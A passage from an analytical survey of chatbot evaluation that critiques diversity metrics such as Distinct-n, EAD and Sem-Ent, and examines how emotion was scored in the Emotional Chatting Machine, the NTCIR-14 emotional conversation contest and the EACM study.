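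They also say that vocabulary size hardly matters once it passes about 30,000. This holds only when the replies contain far fewer tokens than the vocabulary does. For 100,000 tokens, raising V from 30,000 to 150,000 increases the expected count from 28,930 to about 73,000, so the same replies score less than half as high. Their advice to use one common vocabulary size is therefore more important than they suggest.

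Later papers have extended the formula to longer n-grams in incompatible ways. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises the vocabulary size to the power n. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives 900 million possible bigrams, so the expected number of different bigrams among 100,000 is 99,994. Dividing by 99,994 instead of 100,000 barely changes the score, so the length bias returns.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses the same V for every n-gram length from 1 to 5 and caps results at 1. With V = 30,000, a set of 100,000 bigrams, 60,000 of them distinct, would score 2.07 before the cap, so large sets could all score 1 even if their diversity differs.

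### Other ways to control for length

The crudest way to correct for length is to cut all the texts to the same length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) tries this on news summaries, using a compression ratio (the text's original size divided by its compressed size, so a higher number means more repetition). Among six models, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest ratio, at 2.72 against 2.54 for Llama-2. After truncation, Llama-2 had the highest ratio, at 2.96 against 2.39 for StableLM. But truncation discards any repetition near the end of a text, and adding a system with shorter outputs means cutting and rescoring all the others.

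In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) compare each text's diversity only with that of other texts of the same length. They collected 800,000 short stories from two language models, grouped them by word count, and divided each group into ten bands by diversity score. A new story's Diversity Decile is the band its score falls into among stories of the same length. To score chatbot replies this way, somebody would have to build similar bands from conversations.

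The same researchers also show that optimising a biased measure can lead developers to select shorter texts. An earlier method for selecting training examples by diversity had no length control, and the texts it selected were on average 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected. With length control, the gap was about one word.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat length as part of variety instead of a nuisance. Their metric, Canopy Entropy, adds up a model's uncertainty at every step, including whether to stop, and averages the total over many possible outputs. The result estimates how many different texts the model could plausibly produce for a prompt. But the metric requires the model's internal probabilities and wouldn't show that a chatbot gives the same reply to different people.

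Current models usually use a varied vocabulary. *SlopBench* (2026) compares language models with human writing using MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety meant to depend less on length. All 72 combinations of model and text type scored above the human average. Length may explain part of this, but the models also scored higher on emails, where lengths were similar, ranging from 107.3 to 149.8 against 101.5 for people. Mistral Large had a middling vocabulary score but often repeated its opening phrases.

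### Different words, same meaning

Li and colleagues noticed early on that a system can vary its wording without adding content. When they penalised overlap between candidate replies, they got alternatives such as "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". The two share only the word "I", so Distinct-n counts them as varied.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a way to test whether a metric detects differences in meaning or only in wording. Crowdworkers write sets of replies with varied wording and either similar or different content. A measure of wording, such as Distinct-n, should distinguish the two kinds of set less reliably than a measure of meaning.

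*Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (Han, Kim and Chang, 2022) introduces Sem-Ent, a measure of how much a chatbot's replies vary in meaning. A language model turns each reply in the training data into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm sorts these lists into 20 clusters. The researchers then assign the chatbot's replies to the clusters and calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of replies in each cluster. The score ranges from 0, when all the replies fall into one cluster, to log 20, or about 3.0, when they are spread evenly over all 20.

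The test of Sem-Ent combined two chatbots with four ways of choosing words, giving eight settings. People compared the variety of sets of ten replies, and Sem-Ent's Pearson correlation with their judgements was 0.81, against 0.35 for Distinct-3. Eight settings are even fewer than the ten methods used to test EAD, but the gap between the two correlations is large. Entropy over three-word sequences, which takes account of how often each sequence occurs, reached 0.70 without representing meaning, so some of Distinct-n's weakness may come from ignoring frequency.

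*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) offers another approach, using a model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. As Han and colleagues explain, the method compares several replies to the same post, so a chatbot could score well while giving the same varied set of replies to every post.

Measures of diversity in meaning can also reward bad text. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared 12 diversity measures on sets of sentences that had to include given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard, after finding that these agreed with human annotators on 80.6% of pairs. Distinct-4 matched GPT-4o's choice of the more diverse set 62% to 69% of the time, depending on which model wrote the sentences, and the best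 measures of meaning matched it 73% to 81% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4-turbo for deliberately nonsensical sentences, the score on one of the better measures of meaning rose from 20.1 to 35.2. Nonsense is varied in a sense, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should assess diversity without also assessing quality.

### Good replies under the wrong posts

Distinct-n is calculated from the replies alone, so shuffling them among the posts can't change it. If a chatbot replied suitably to 500 posts with good news and 500 with bad, swapping the two sets of replies would cut its joint rate from 100% to nearly zero but leave Distinct-n unchanged.

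Shuffling the replies among the posts would not change Distinct-1, because the words would be the same. EAD would not change either, because it uses the same word counts plus a fixed vocabulary size. Sem-Ent would also stay the same, because each reply would remain in its cluster. Han and colleagues acknowledge that Sem-Ent ignores how well a reply fits its context and should always be used with a measure that takes this into account. BLEU would usually fall, because each reference belongs to a particular post.

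Shuffling the words within each reply leaves Distinct-1 unchanged and tends to raise Distinct-n scores for longer n-grams. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled the words of GPT-4-turbo's sentences, average Distinct-4 rose from 93.04 to 99.94 out of 100, because scrambling broke up phrases the sentences shared.

A low score can also be misleading. If ten bereaved people each receive "I am so sorry for your loss", all ten replies may be suitable, but together they contain only 7 different words out of 70, which gives a Distinct-1 of 0.10. Human replies are often repetitive too. Han and colleagues found that almost half of the replies in DailyDialog's training conversations fell into five of the 20 clusters.

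### A Distinct-1 of 0.785

*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models on long Chinese posts from people seeking psychological help, using two test sets of 2,000 posts each, Empathy-QA and PsyQA. Twenty members of the public also ranked the models' replies to a sample of 100 posts, considering fluency, understanding of the problem, comfort and practical advice together. Empathy-R1 is the researchers' own model, and EmoLLM is an earlier one for mental health.

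| Test set and model | BLEU-1 | Distinct-1 | Mean of four metrics | Ranked first by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy-QA, Empathy-R1 | 0.314 | 0.375 | 0.262 | 44.3% |
| Empathy-QA, EmoLLM | 0.004 | 0.785 | 0.228 | 2.6% |
| PsyQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.124 | 0.383 | 0.194 | 28.0% |
| PsyQA, EmoLLM | 0.022 | 0.781 | 0.237 | 2.3% |

EmoLLM had by far the highest Distinct-1 on both test sets but came last in the human rankings. Yao and colleagues attribute its high Distinct-1 to the brevity of its replies, because its developers designed it for short exchanges and a short reply has little room for repetition.

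The Distinct-1 values are so high that the researchers probably calculated a score for each reply and then averaged the scores, though the paper doesn't say so. If Empathy-R1's replies averaged only 200 words, 2,000 of them would contain 400,000 words, and a score of 0.375 for the whole set would require 150,000 different words. A per-reply average can't detect a chatbot that sends everybody the same message, which was the fault Distinct-n was supposed to measure.

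Yao and colleagues take EmoLLM's BLEU-1 of 0.004 as a sign that its replies were irrelevant, but short replies could also produce that score. If a reply is one-sixth as long as the reference and 60% of its words match, the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 6), or 0.0067, and BLEU-1 is 0.004. The human rankings are much better evidence that the replies were poor.

The paper also averages BLEU-1, Distinct-1 and two other word-overlap metrics into one overall score, so EmoLLM's variety offsets its near-zero overlap. On PsyQA, EmoLLM has a higher average than DeepSeek-R1, although people gave DeepSeek-R1 the top rank twelve times as often as EmoLLM.

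## The Emotional Chatting Machine: two human scores read together

*Emotional Chatting Machine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) reports joint figures for three chatbots alongside separate averages for content and emotion, so readers can check how much the averages leave out.

### Writing a reply with a required emotion

The Emotional Chatting Machine (ECM) receives a post and an emotion category (anger, disgust, happiness, liking, sadness or "other"), and must write a reply that fits the post and expresses that emotion. In one of the paper's examples, somebody posts that they are having their worst day ever because traffic made them late. ECM replies "It's depressing." if the category is sadness, and "Keep smiling! Things will get better." if it is happiness. An ordinary Seq2seq model, which takes no category, replies "You were late."

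ECM is a Seq2seq model with three additions. It represents the required emotion category as a list of numbers, keeps an internal emotion state that fades as the reply progresses, and sets at each step how much probability to give words from a separate emotional vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues compared it with plain Seq2seq and with a simpler emotion model, Emb, which has only the first addition.

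The training data consisted of about 4.4 million replies to 218,000 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. That was too many replies to label by hand, so the researchers trained a classifier on a much smaller hand-labelled set and used it to assign each reply to one of six emotion categories. The classifier chose the correct category for 62.3% of test sentences.

### Perplexity and emotion accuracy

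Zhou and colleagues rejected BLEU because Liu and colleagues had found that it correlates poorly with human judgement. For content they used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text written by people:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ))

Here m is the number of words in the human reply, and p(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to word t, given the post and the earlier words. A perplexity of 66 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 66 words at every step, so lower is better.

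Unlike BLEU, this doesn't require matching words, but it is an odd measure of whether a chatbot's replies are relevant, because it is calculated without them. It still depends on a reference reply.

The Emotional Chatting Machine paper measured emotion by emotion accuracy, the share of generated replies that a classifier puts in the required category. The same classifier had labelled the training data.

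| System | Perplexity | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 68.0 | 17.9% |
| Emb | 62.5 | 72.4% |
| ECM | 65.9 | 77.3% |

Emb has the best perplexity and ECM the best emotion accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ECM's perplexity is somewhat worse because its training also rewards choosing correctly between emotional and ordinary words. They give more weight to emotion accuracy because they consider even the replies of the model with a perplexity of 68.0 fluent.

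### What the annotators scored

For the human evaluation, the researchers sampled 200 posts and collected six replies to each from every system, or 1,200 replies per system. Emb and ECM generated one reply for each emotion category. Seq2seq can't take an emotion category as input, so the researchers used its six highest-ranked replies.

Three annotators saw the post, the required emotion category and the replies in random order. They scored Content from 0 to 2, according to whether a reply was appropriate and natural and could plausibly have come from a person. The Emotion score, which measures emotion consistency, was 1 if the reply expressed the required category and 0 if it didn't. If the required category was "disgust", a disgusted reply to good news would therefore score 1 for Emotion, and only the Content score could penalise it.

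Fleiss' kappa was 0.441 for Content and 0.757 for Emotion. Given how often the annotators used each score, these values imply that two annotators agreed on Content about 65% of the time and on Emotion about 90%. Part of the difference comes from Content's three-point scale, since a 1 against a 2 counts as a full disagreement. But a reply needs a 2 for top marks, so disagreements over Content also make the joint results noisier.

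| Scores | Seq2seq | Emb | ECM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content 2, Emotion 1 | 9.0% | 22.8% | 27.2% |
| Content 1, Emotion 1 | 5.1% | 9.3% | 10.8% |
| Content 0, Emotion 1 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Content 2, Emotion 0 | 37.6% | 27.1% | 24.2% |
| Content 1, Emotion 0 | 28.0% | 19.1% | 15.5% |
| Content 0, Emotion 0 | 19.2% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Average Content, as printed | 1.255 | 1.256 | 1.299 |
| Average Emotion, as printed | 0.152 | 0.363 | 0.424 |

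The three systems have almost the same average Content score, but ECM gets top marks on both scores three times as often as Seq2seq. Nearly three-quarters of ECM's results still miss the top mark on at least one score. The ranking stays the same if a Content score of 1 also counts as a pass, with joint rates of 38.0% for ECM, 32.1% for Emb and 14.1% for Seq2seq.

These are probably percentages of individual judgements, not of replies. Seq2seq's average Emotion score for the "like" category is 0.337. If each of the 200 replies had one final score, 67 passes would give 0.335 and 68 would give 0.340, so 0.337 would be impossible. With three judgements per reply, 202 passes out of 600 round to 0.337. If so, a reply that only one of the three annotators gave top marks would count as a third of a success in the joint rate, whereas under a majority vote it would count as zero.

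### Content averages that don't match

The average Content scores can be recalculated from the cross-table. ECM scored 2 in 51.4% of cases and 1 in 26.3%, which gives 2 × 0.514 + 0.263 = 1.291. The same calculation gives 1.282 for Emb and 1.263 for Seq2seq. None of these matches the printed average, although the recalculated Emotion averages do, to within rounding.

The "other" category is the most likely explanation. The paper also reports scores for each of the five named emotions, and the averages of those scores match the recalculated figures for all three systems. So the cross-table probably covers only those five emotions, or 1,000 replies per system, while the reported Content averages cover all six categories.

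Zhou and colleagues treat ECM's lead over Emb in Content (1.299 against 1.256) as evidence that ECM can control the weight of emotion and still write appropriate replies. For the five named emotions, the lead is only 0.009. If the explanation is right, nearly all of the lead comes from the "other" replies, where ECM would have averaged about 1.34 and Emb about 1.13.

### Why multiplying the two rates doesn't work

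ECM got the top score of 2 for Content in 51.4% of cases and expressed the required emotion in 42.4%. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in 21.8% of cases (0.514 × 0.424), but both happened in 27.2%. ECM got a 2 for Content 64% of the time when it expressed the required emotion, compared with 42% when it didn't. The scores are therefore not statistically independent, so when a footnote in the paper calls Content and Emotion independent metrics, it presumably means that annotators scored them separately.

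Some of the connection exists because certain emotions are easier on both counts:

| Required emotion | ECM Content | ECM Emotion | Seq2seq Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1.460 | 0.697 | 1.308 |
| Happy | 1.428 | 0.700 | 1.223 |
| Sad | 1.352 | 0.313 | 1.270 |
| Disgust | 1.233 | 0.193 | 1.285 |
| Angry | 0.980 | 0.217 | 1.223 |

Differences between these categories account for about 30% of the covariance between ECM's two scores. The rest arises within categories, perhaps because garbled replies rarely express a recognisable emotion, or because annotators who liked a reply scored it generously on both measures. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

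ECM scores lower than Seq2seq on Content for disgust and anger, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training data. That could explain the anger result, since anger had only 234,635 replies. But disgust had 689,295, more than sadness (537,028) or happiness (306,364), and ECM did well on Content for both of those. A simpler possibility is that disgust and anger are often the wrong response to a post, so a system that expresses them as instructed is less likely to write an appropriate reply. Zhou and colleagues do note that ECM struggles with rare combinations, such as an angry reply to a happy post.

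### How fair the comparison with Seq2seq is

Seq2seq wasn't given the required emotion, so it could match it only by chance. Its joint rate can't exceed its Emotion rate of 15.2%, so even perfect Content scores would have left it far behind ECM. The evaluation also set Seq2seq's fifth- and sixth-ranked replies against replies that ECM ranked first for their category. The gap between the joint rates, 9.0% for Seq2seq and 27.2% for ECM, shows that giving a model the category helps it express that category, a useful but unsurprising result. It doesn't show that Seq2seq's replies suited the speaker's mood less often, because nobody scored that.

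Emb is a better comparison because it was also told which emotion to express. ECM's joint rate is 4.4 percentage points higher than Emb's. Treating each system's results as 1,000 independent replies gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.2 points for the difference, but this is only a rough guide because each post appears several times. Almost all of the gain comes from ECM expressing the required emotion more often. When the emotion was right, ECM's replies got the top Content score 64% of the time and Emb's 63%.

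The annotators also compared replies from two systems at a time and chose the one they preferred. They chose ECM over Seq2seq 61.4% of the time and over Emb 56.9% of the time. They preferred Emb to Seq2seq by 60.2% to 38.8%, but one of these two figures is probably a misprint, because they add up to 99.0% while the other pairs add up to 100%.

Annotators preferred ECM to Seq2seq 61.4% of the time, which is compatible with ECM's joint rate being three times as high. Suppose that annotators always preferred a reply with top marks on both scores to one without, and chose at random when both or neither had them. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, ECM would beat Seq2seq about 59% of the time, because most choices would be random. The same calculation predicts only 52% against Emb, so annotators liked ECM's replies somewhat more than the joint rates suggest.

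*CDL* (2020), which introduces another system for writing replies with a required emotion, repeats the cross-table with 200 posts from a related Chinese dataset. ECM's joint rate there is 27.1%, below the 28.7% of a rival called EmoDS, even though ECM has slightly higher averages for both Content (1.256 against 1.254) and Emotion (0.483 against 0.460). However, the Emotion averages conflict with the cross-table, which adds up to Emotion rates of 44.3% for ECM and 48.3% for EmoDS. The joint rates and the averages may therefore rank the two systems differently only because the tables include different replies, or because of a mistake.

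### The classifier compared with people

In the original evaluation, the classifier found the required emotion in 77.3% of ECM's replies, while annotators found it in 42.4% on average. ECM was trained on the classifier's labels, so it probably learned the classifier's mistakes too, and the classifier then counted those mistakes as successes. ECM's emotional vocabulary may also have raised the classifier's score, since obvious emotion words are easy for a classifier to spot. Removing this vocabulary lowered emotion accuracy to 73.1%, a bigger drop than from removing either of ECM's other two components.

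The classifier was much better at ranking the systems, and put Seq2seq, Emb and ECM in the same order as people did. In *CDL*, a classifier with 65.6% accuracy also ranked five systems in the same order as the annotators, although ECM scored 75.3% with the classifier and 48.3% with people. Emotion accuracy therefore seems usable for comparing similar systems, but it greatly overstates how often they succeed.

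Researchers still use classifiers in this way. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a method that changes a model's internal activity to shift the emotion of its text. An external classifier detected a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases. Because the classifier is external, the risk of circularity is lower. Detecting a shift between two texts is also easier than naming the emotion of one.

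Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, compared a similar classifier's scores with ratings from 190 people. They made a language model's text more emotional in eight steps and correlated the average human rating at each step with the classifier's score. The mean correlation over six emotions was 0.776, ranging from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. Each correlation rests on only eight averages, and two series that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if they show effects of different sizes. At the strongest setting, the classifier's scores for disgust and fear were close to the maximum of 1, while people rated them about 4.8 out of 7. For anger, the classifier scored low relative to people, whose ratings rose from 0.9 to 3.1 while its score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. Its disgust score for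 the same texts rose above 0.5.

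## The NTCIR-14 contest: emotion counts only after coherence and fluency

Annotators gave each of the Emotional Chatting Machine's replies separate marks for content and emotion. A 2019 contest inspired by that system replaced the two marks with a single label from 0 to 2, which emotion could affect only if the reply made sense.

### Five emotions for every post

An earlier contest took place in 2017 at NLPCC, the China Computer Federation's annual conference on Chinese language processing. The federation's *Shared Tasks in NLPCC 2017 Call for Participation* (2017) required replies to be appropriate in content and "adequate in emotion". For example, if a user writes that their cat died yesterday, a chatbot could express sadness or offer comfort. The survey *Emotionally-Aware Chatbots* (2019) lists more than a million Weibo conversations as the contest's training data and 200 as its test set.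 It also dates the growing interest in emotionally aware chatbots from this contest.

The second contest, Chinese Emotional Conversation Generation, was part of NTCIR-14, one of a series of Japanese conferences where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. Zhang and Huang (2019, *Overview of the NTCIR-14 Short Text Generation Subtask*) chose 200 Weibo posts that readers could understand without further context, 40 for each of five emotions: liking, sadness, disgust, anger and happiness. Each system had to write five replies to every post, one per emotion, for a total of 1,000 replies.

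Only one request in five therefore matched the emotion of the post. A chatbot replying to somebody grieving for a cat would have had to write a happy reply and a disgusted one as well as a sad one. The examples in both contests are about comforting people, but the NTCIR-14 annotators checked emotion consistency, not emotional appropriateness.

Eleven teams submitted 21 runs, a run being one system's full set of replies. The results cover 16 runs from ten teams.

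### How a reply got its label

The annotators considered three criteria. Coherence required a reply to follow logically from the post and stay on its topic, and fluency required acceptable grammar and natural language. The third was emotion consistency. The procedure had two steps:

1. If the reply is not both coherent and fluent, label it 0 and stop.
2. Otherwise, label it 2 if it expresses the required emotion and 1 if it doesn't.

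Zhang and Huang illustrate this with replies to the post "Men that can cook are so cool!"

| Reply (translated) | Required emotion | Coherent and fluent | Right emotion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man that can cook are sure cool!" | Like | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| "lol, I agree." | Like | Yes | No | 1 |
| "Which movie is this from?" | Disgust | No | Yes | 0 |
| "I love you will" | Disgust | No | Yes | 0 |
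| "Same to you." | Like | No | No | 0 |

Neither a question about a film nor "I love you will" seems to express disgust, so the two "yes" entries may be mistakes. The labels would be 0 either way.

The two-step design came from NTCIR-13, which didn't score emotion. *Overview of the NTCIR-13 Short Text Conversation Task* (Shang, Sakai and colleagues, 2017) describes the earlier rule, which also gave 0 to any reply that wasn't fluent and coherent. To get a 2, a reply had to make sense without further context and tell the post's author something new. NTCIR-14 replaced these two requirements with emotion consistency. The first reply in the table gets full marks under the new rule, but it would have got at most 1 under the old one because it only repeats the post.

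The old rule did not always separate kind replies from mocking ones, though. *Evaluation Methods of Emotional Expression in Short Text Conversation* (Wu, Shih and Chien, 2019) describes two replies to someone worn out by endless overtime. One wishes them a weekend without work and an extra day off, while the other wishes them overtime at the weekend and laughs. Both had the top label. The NTCIR-14 rule would not reliably separate them either, because the mocking reply might well pass as "happy" if happiness was the required emotion.

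Seq2seq models sometimes get stuck repeating a word, so the organisers ruled that a fluent reply could repeat a word or phrase up to three times. "Yes" seven times in a row was not fluent, but "Sad, sad, sad." was, and it could presumably have earned full marks as a reply to a sad post if the system had been asked for sadness.

### Three annotators and a default of zero

The organisers pooled the replies, removed duplicates and sent the rest to Baidu's crowdsourcing service, where three trained annotators labelled each one. The overview gives the total as 15,263 post-reply pairs, but its agreement figures add up to 15,303.

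| Agreement | Pairs | Share | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 9,527 | 62% | The shared label |
| Two agree | 5,150 | 34% | The majority label |
| All different | 626 | 4% | 0 |

At least two of the three annotators chose the same label for 96% of pairs, which Zhang and Huang call fairly good agreement. But with only three possible labels, much of that agreement could occur by chance. Across the 16 runs, 66% of the final labels were 0, 19% were 1 and 15% were 2. If annotators assigned labels at random in those proportions, at least two would match about 89% of the time. Full agreement is more informative, since all three annotators agreed on 62% of pairs, compared with about 30% expected by chance. If the individual labels had roughly the same proportions as the final ones, Fleiss' kappa was about 0.47.

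The organisers set the 626 three-way splits to 0 because they considered the quality of these replies unreliable. This choice is questionable because in a three-way split the three annotators gave 0, 1 and 2, so two of them considered the reply coherent and fluent. A majority vote on coherence and fluency alone would have accepted the reply. The mean and median of the three labels are both 1.

The default can also lower a reply's final label when an annotator rates the reply higher. A reply with labels 0, 1 and 1 gets a final label of 1. If one of the annotators who gave it a 1 instead decides that it expresses the required emotion, the labels become 0, 1 and 2, and the final label drops to 0.

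Using the median instead would have raised the average label by about 0.04 if the splits were spread evenly over the runs. They were probably uneven, because annotators have little to disagree about when most of a run's replies are nonsense. The runs in fourth and fifth place were 0.012 apart, so thirteen more splits in the fifth-place run than in the fourth would be enough to reverse their order. The overview doesn't give the number of splits for each run. NTCIR-13 avoided the problem by adding up the three labels, so a reply with a three-way split got 3 points out of 6.

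Other evidence suggests that people agree less about whether a reply makes sense than about its emotion. Wu and colleagues had 78 students answer a short questionnaire about posts and replies. Fleiss' kappa was 0.077 for whether a reply was fluent and 0.133 for whether it was consistent with the post, but 0.277 for whether it was mocking and 0.368 for whether it was consoling. All of these are low, and the value for fluency may partly reflect the prevalence problem. The Emotional Chatting Machine's annotators also agreed less about content than about emotion. If this was also true at NTCIR-14, whether a reply's emotion counted depended on the less reliable judgements of coherence and fluency.

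### The average label and the full-mark count

The contest ranked runs by their average label. The best, RUCIR_1 from Renmin University of China, reached 0.953 out of 2, with full marks for 345 of its 1,000 replies. This table shows eight of the 16 runs:

| Run | Coherent and fluent (label 1 or 2) | Full marks (label 2) | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUCIR_1 | 608 | 345 | 0.953 |
| TUA1_1 | 557 | 264 | 0.821 |
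| TUA1_2 | 546 | 268 | 0.814 |
| RUCIR_2 | 540 | 198 | 0.738 |
| TKUIM_2 | 493 | 233 | 0.726 |
| 1194_1 | 419 | 99 | 0.518 |
| TMUNLP_1 | 223 | 97 | 0.320 |
| CKIP_2 | 160 | 132 | 0.292 |

The average label is the sum of the two middle columns divided by 1,000, because a reply with full marks counts once for making sense and once more for its emotion. A reply gets full marks only if it meets all three criteria (coherence, fluency and emotion), and 345 of the 1,000 replies (34.5%) did.

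The same run ranks first on both measures, but much of the order below it differs. TKUIM_2 has 35 more full-mark replies than RUCIR_2 but a slightly lower average. CKIP_2 has 132 full-mark replies to 1194_1's 99, but its average is far lower, at 0.292 against 0.518. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 runs, 13 change order. Eight of those involve one of CKIP's two runs, and most of the others are between close neighbours.

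Few of CKIP_2's replies made sense, but 83% of those that did expressed the required emotion, compared with 24% for 1194_1. A system could reach 20% by ignoring the requested emotion and sending the same recognisably cheerful reply for all five emotions. Nearly three-quarters of 1194_1's full-mark replies were for liking or happiness.

How CKIP_2 and 1194_1 compare therefore depends on the value of a sensible reply with the wrong emotion. Suppose a full-mark reply is worth 1 and a reply with label 1 is worth w. Then:

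score = (number of 2s) + w × (number of 1s)

If a reply with the wrong emotion is worth w times as much as a perfect one, CKIP_2 scores 132 + 28w and 1194_1 scores 99 + 320w, so 1194_1 is ahead when w is above about 0.11. RUCIR_2 and TKUIM_2 tie when w is about 0.43. Averaging the labels sets w at 0.5, which puts RUCIR_2 ahead, but the organisers give no reason for that value. With w at 0.4, TKUIM_2 would have come fourth. RUCIR_1 wins at every value of w from 0 to 1.

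Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If the replies are treated as independent, RUCIR_2's lead of 0.012 over TKUIM_2 is about a third of its standard error, which is too small to rank the two systems by average. TKUIM_2's lead in full marks is nearly two standard errors, which is suggestive at best. The contrast between CKIP_2 and 1194_1 is much firmer, since 1194_1 leads on the average by more than seven standard errors and CKIP_2 leads on full marks by a little over two.

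The average also penalizes ignoring emotion only lightly. A chatbot could write one coherent, fluent and cheerful reply to each post and submit it five times. It would get a 2 when the required emotion was happiness and a 1 for each of the other four, for an average of 1.2, which would have won the contest easily. A chatbot that always expressed the right emotion but made sense only 47% of the time would have averaged 0.94 and lost to RUCIR_1. Yet the second chatbot would have earned full marks on 47% of its replies, compared with 20% for the first. Zhang and Huang suspect that the higher-scoring systems did not give much weight to emotion consistency, and the scoring gave teams little reason to.

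### How RUCIR_1 won

*RUCIR at NTCIR-14 STC-3 Task* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the team's two runs. RUCIR_2 was a Seq2seq model that took the required emotion as an input and gave extra probability to emotional words. RUCIR_1 added six more Seq2seq models, each adjusted to one emotion category, and a set of hand-written templates. If the program found a suitable keyword in the post, it put the word into an emotional template and ranked the result first. Otherwise, a formula picked the best candidate by its emotional words and the number of words it shared with the post.

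The additions raised the average label by 0.215. About a third of the gain (0.068) came from more replies making sense, and the rest (0.147) from more replies getting full marks. Zhang and Huang credit the templates, which is plausible because a person has already checked each template's grammar and supplied its emotion. But the extra models and the ranking formula were added at the same time, so the two runs can't show how much the templates contributed.

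Replies with label 1 or 2 are coherent and fluent, but a 1 means that the reply failed on emotion. RUCIR_2 had 540 replies with either label, fewer than RUCIR_1 and both TUA1 runs. The team also points out that 342 of these had label 1, more than in any other run, and misreads this as evidence that RUCIR_2's replies were more coherent and fluent.

### Why anger and disgust scored badly

Adding up the results of all 16 runs gives 3,200 replies for each required emotion.

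| Required emotion | Coherent and fluent | Full marks | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 35.2% | 23.2% | 0.58 |
| Sadness | 35.3% | 18.2% | 0.53 |
| Liking | 30.9% | 19.5% | 0.50 |
| Disgust | 34.3% | 7.2% | 0.42 |
| Anger | 33.2% | 6.9% | 0.40 |

The systems' replies made sense about equally often for every emotion, but those for anger and disgust scored worse because they seldom expressed those emotions. The difference is less visible in the average label, where happiness scores less than one and a half times as high as anger, than in full marks, where it scores more than three times as high. Zhang and Huang also noticed the low full-mark counts and suggest that the training data contained too few angry and disgusted replies.

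*TMUNLP System at the NTCIR-14 STC3 Task* (Hsing, Chen and Chang, 2019) includes some of the system's replies. One post complains about one strange dream after another and terrible sleep, and ends with a row of angry faces. The system's reply for disgust was "What's wrong?", and its reply for anger, also "What's wrong?", differed by one Chinese character. Of the system's 200 replies for disgust, 42 were coherent and fluent, and none of those 42 expressed disgust.

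"What's wrong?" is a good reply to someone who has slept badly, but here it could earn at most a 1. Some of the missing full marks may therefore have required replies that nobody would want a chatbot to send.

### The emotions behind the zeros

Stopping at the first failure means that annotators don't have to decide whether a garbled sentence expresses sadness, and a system can't earn points just by answering every post with emotional words. It also lets readers get the joint rate directly from the label counts.

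But two-thirds of the labels in this contest were 0, and the published results don't show whether those replies expressed the required emotion. CKIP_2 had 840 zeros, so its overall rate of emotion consistency could be anywhere from 13.2%, if none of those replies expressed the required emotion, to 97.2%, if all of them did. For 1194_1 the range is 9.9% to 68.0%. CKIP_2 was clearly better among replies that made sense, but we can't tell which system was better at expressing a required emotion across all its replies.

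The same rule would have hidden much less in the Emotional Chatting Machine's evaluation, where only 22.3% of results had a Content score of 0. At NTCIR-14, a fluent reply about the wrong subject, a relevant reply with broken grammar and a string of gibberish also all get a 0, so a team with 800 zeros can't tell from its score whether to work on grammar or relevance.

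## The Emotion-aware Chat Machine: a reply counts only if it passes both tests

Wei and colleagues tested their Emotion-aware Chat Machine (EACM) in the same year as NTCIR-14. Their annotators labelled both the meaning and the emotion of every reply, while NTCIR-14's annotators did not judge the emotion of replies that made no sense. The EACM results therefore show how often replies fail only one test and how often they fail both.

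### A chatbot that chooses its own emotion

ECM needs an emotion category before it can write a reply, which Wei and colleagues consider unrealistic for a working chatbot. A badly chosen category also leads to bad replies. In one of their examples, a user regrets that many photos haven't been exported yet. Given the category "happy", ECM answers "Haha, you've got a better taste." An annotator checking emotion consistency would have to pass this reply. EACM receives only the post, and replies that it would like to see the photos too but unfortunately has no chance.

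EACM predicts a suitable emotion before it writes a reply. One part of the network learns to recognise the emotion of the post, and another represents the post's meaning. The system weighs the two and scores each of ECM's six emotion categories. It needs the meaning because copying the post's emotion is sometimes wrong. Wei and colleagues give the example of the post "I'm so sad that you broke my heart", to which a sad reply would be out of place.

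A Seq2seq generator then uses all six scores at every step, so a reply can mix emotions. The two parts learn together by minimising a combined loss, or measure of error:

loss = α × (emotion loss) + (1 − α) × (word-prediction loss)

The emotion loss measures mistakes about both the post's emotion and the reply's. As with ECM, a classifier labeled the emotions in the Weibo training data, this time with 72.6% accuracy.

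The successor, TG-EACM, appeared in a journal in 2021. *Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine* describes it as also using "target information", where the target is the human reply that the model learns to produce.

Neither EACM nor TG-EACM is given an emotion category to express, so annotators judge emotional appropriateness, meaning whether a reply's emotion suits the post. The predicted emotion could also be compared with that of the human reference reply. In *Target Guided Emotion Aware Chat Machine*, the two matched only 43% to 44% of the time, yet annotators passed 88.5% of EACM's replies and 91% of TG-EACM's on emotion. Part of this gap arises because several emotions can suit one post but a single reference reply can't represent them all, a problem BLEU shares. The rest probably comes from the leniency of the annotators' test, which fails a reply only if its emotion clearly clashes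 with the post.

### Two hundred posts and three graduate students

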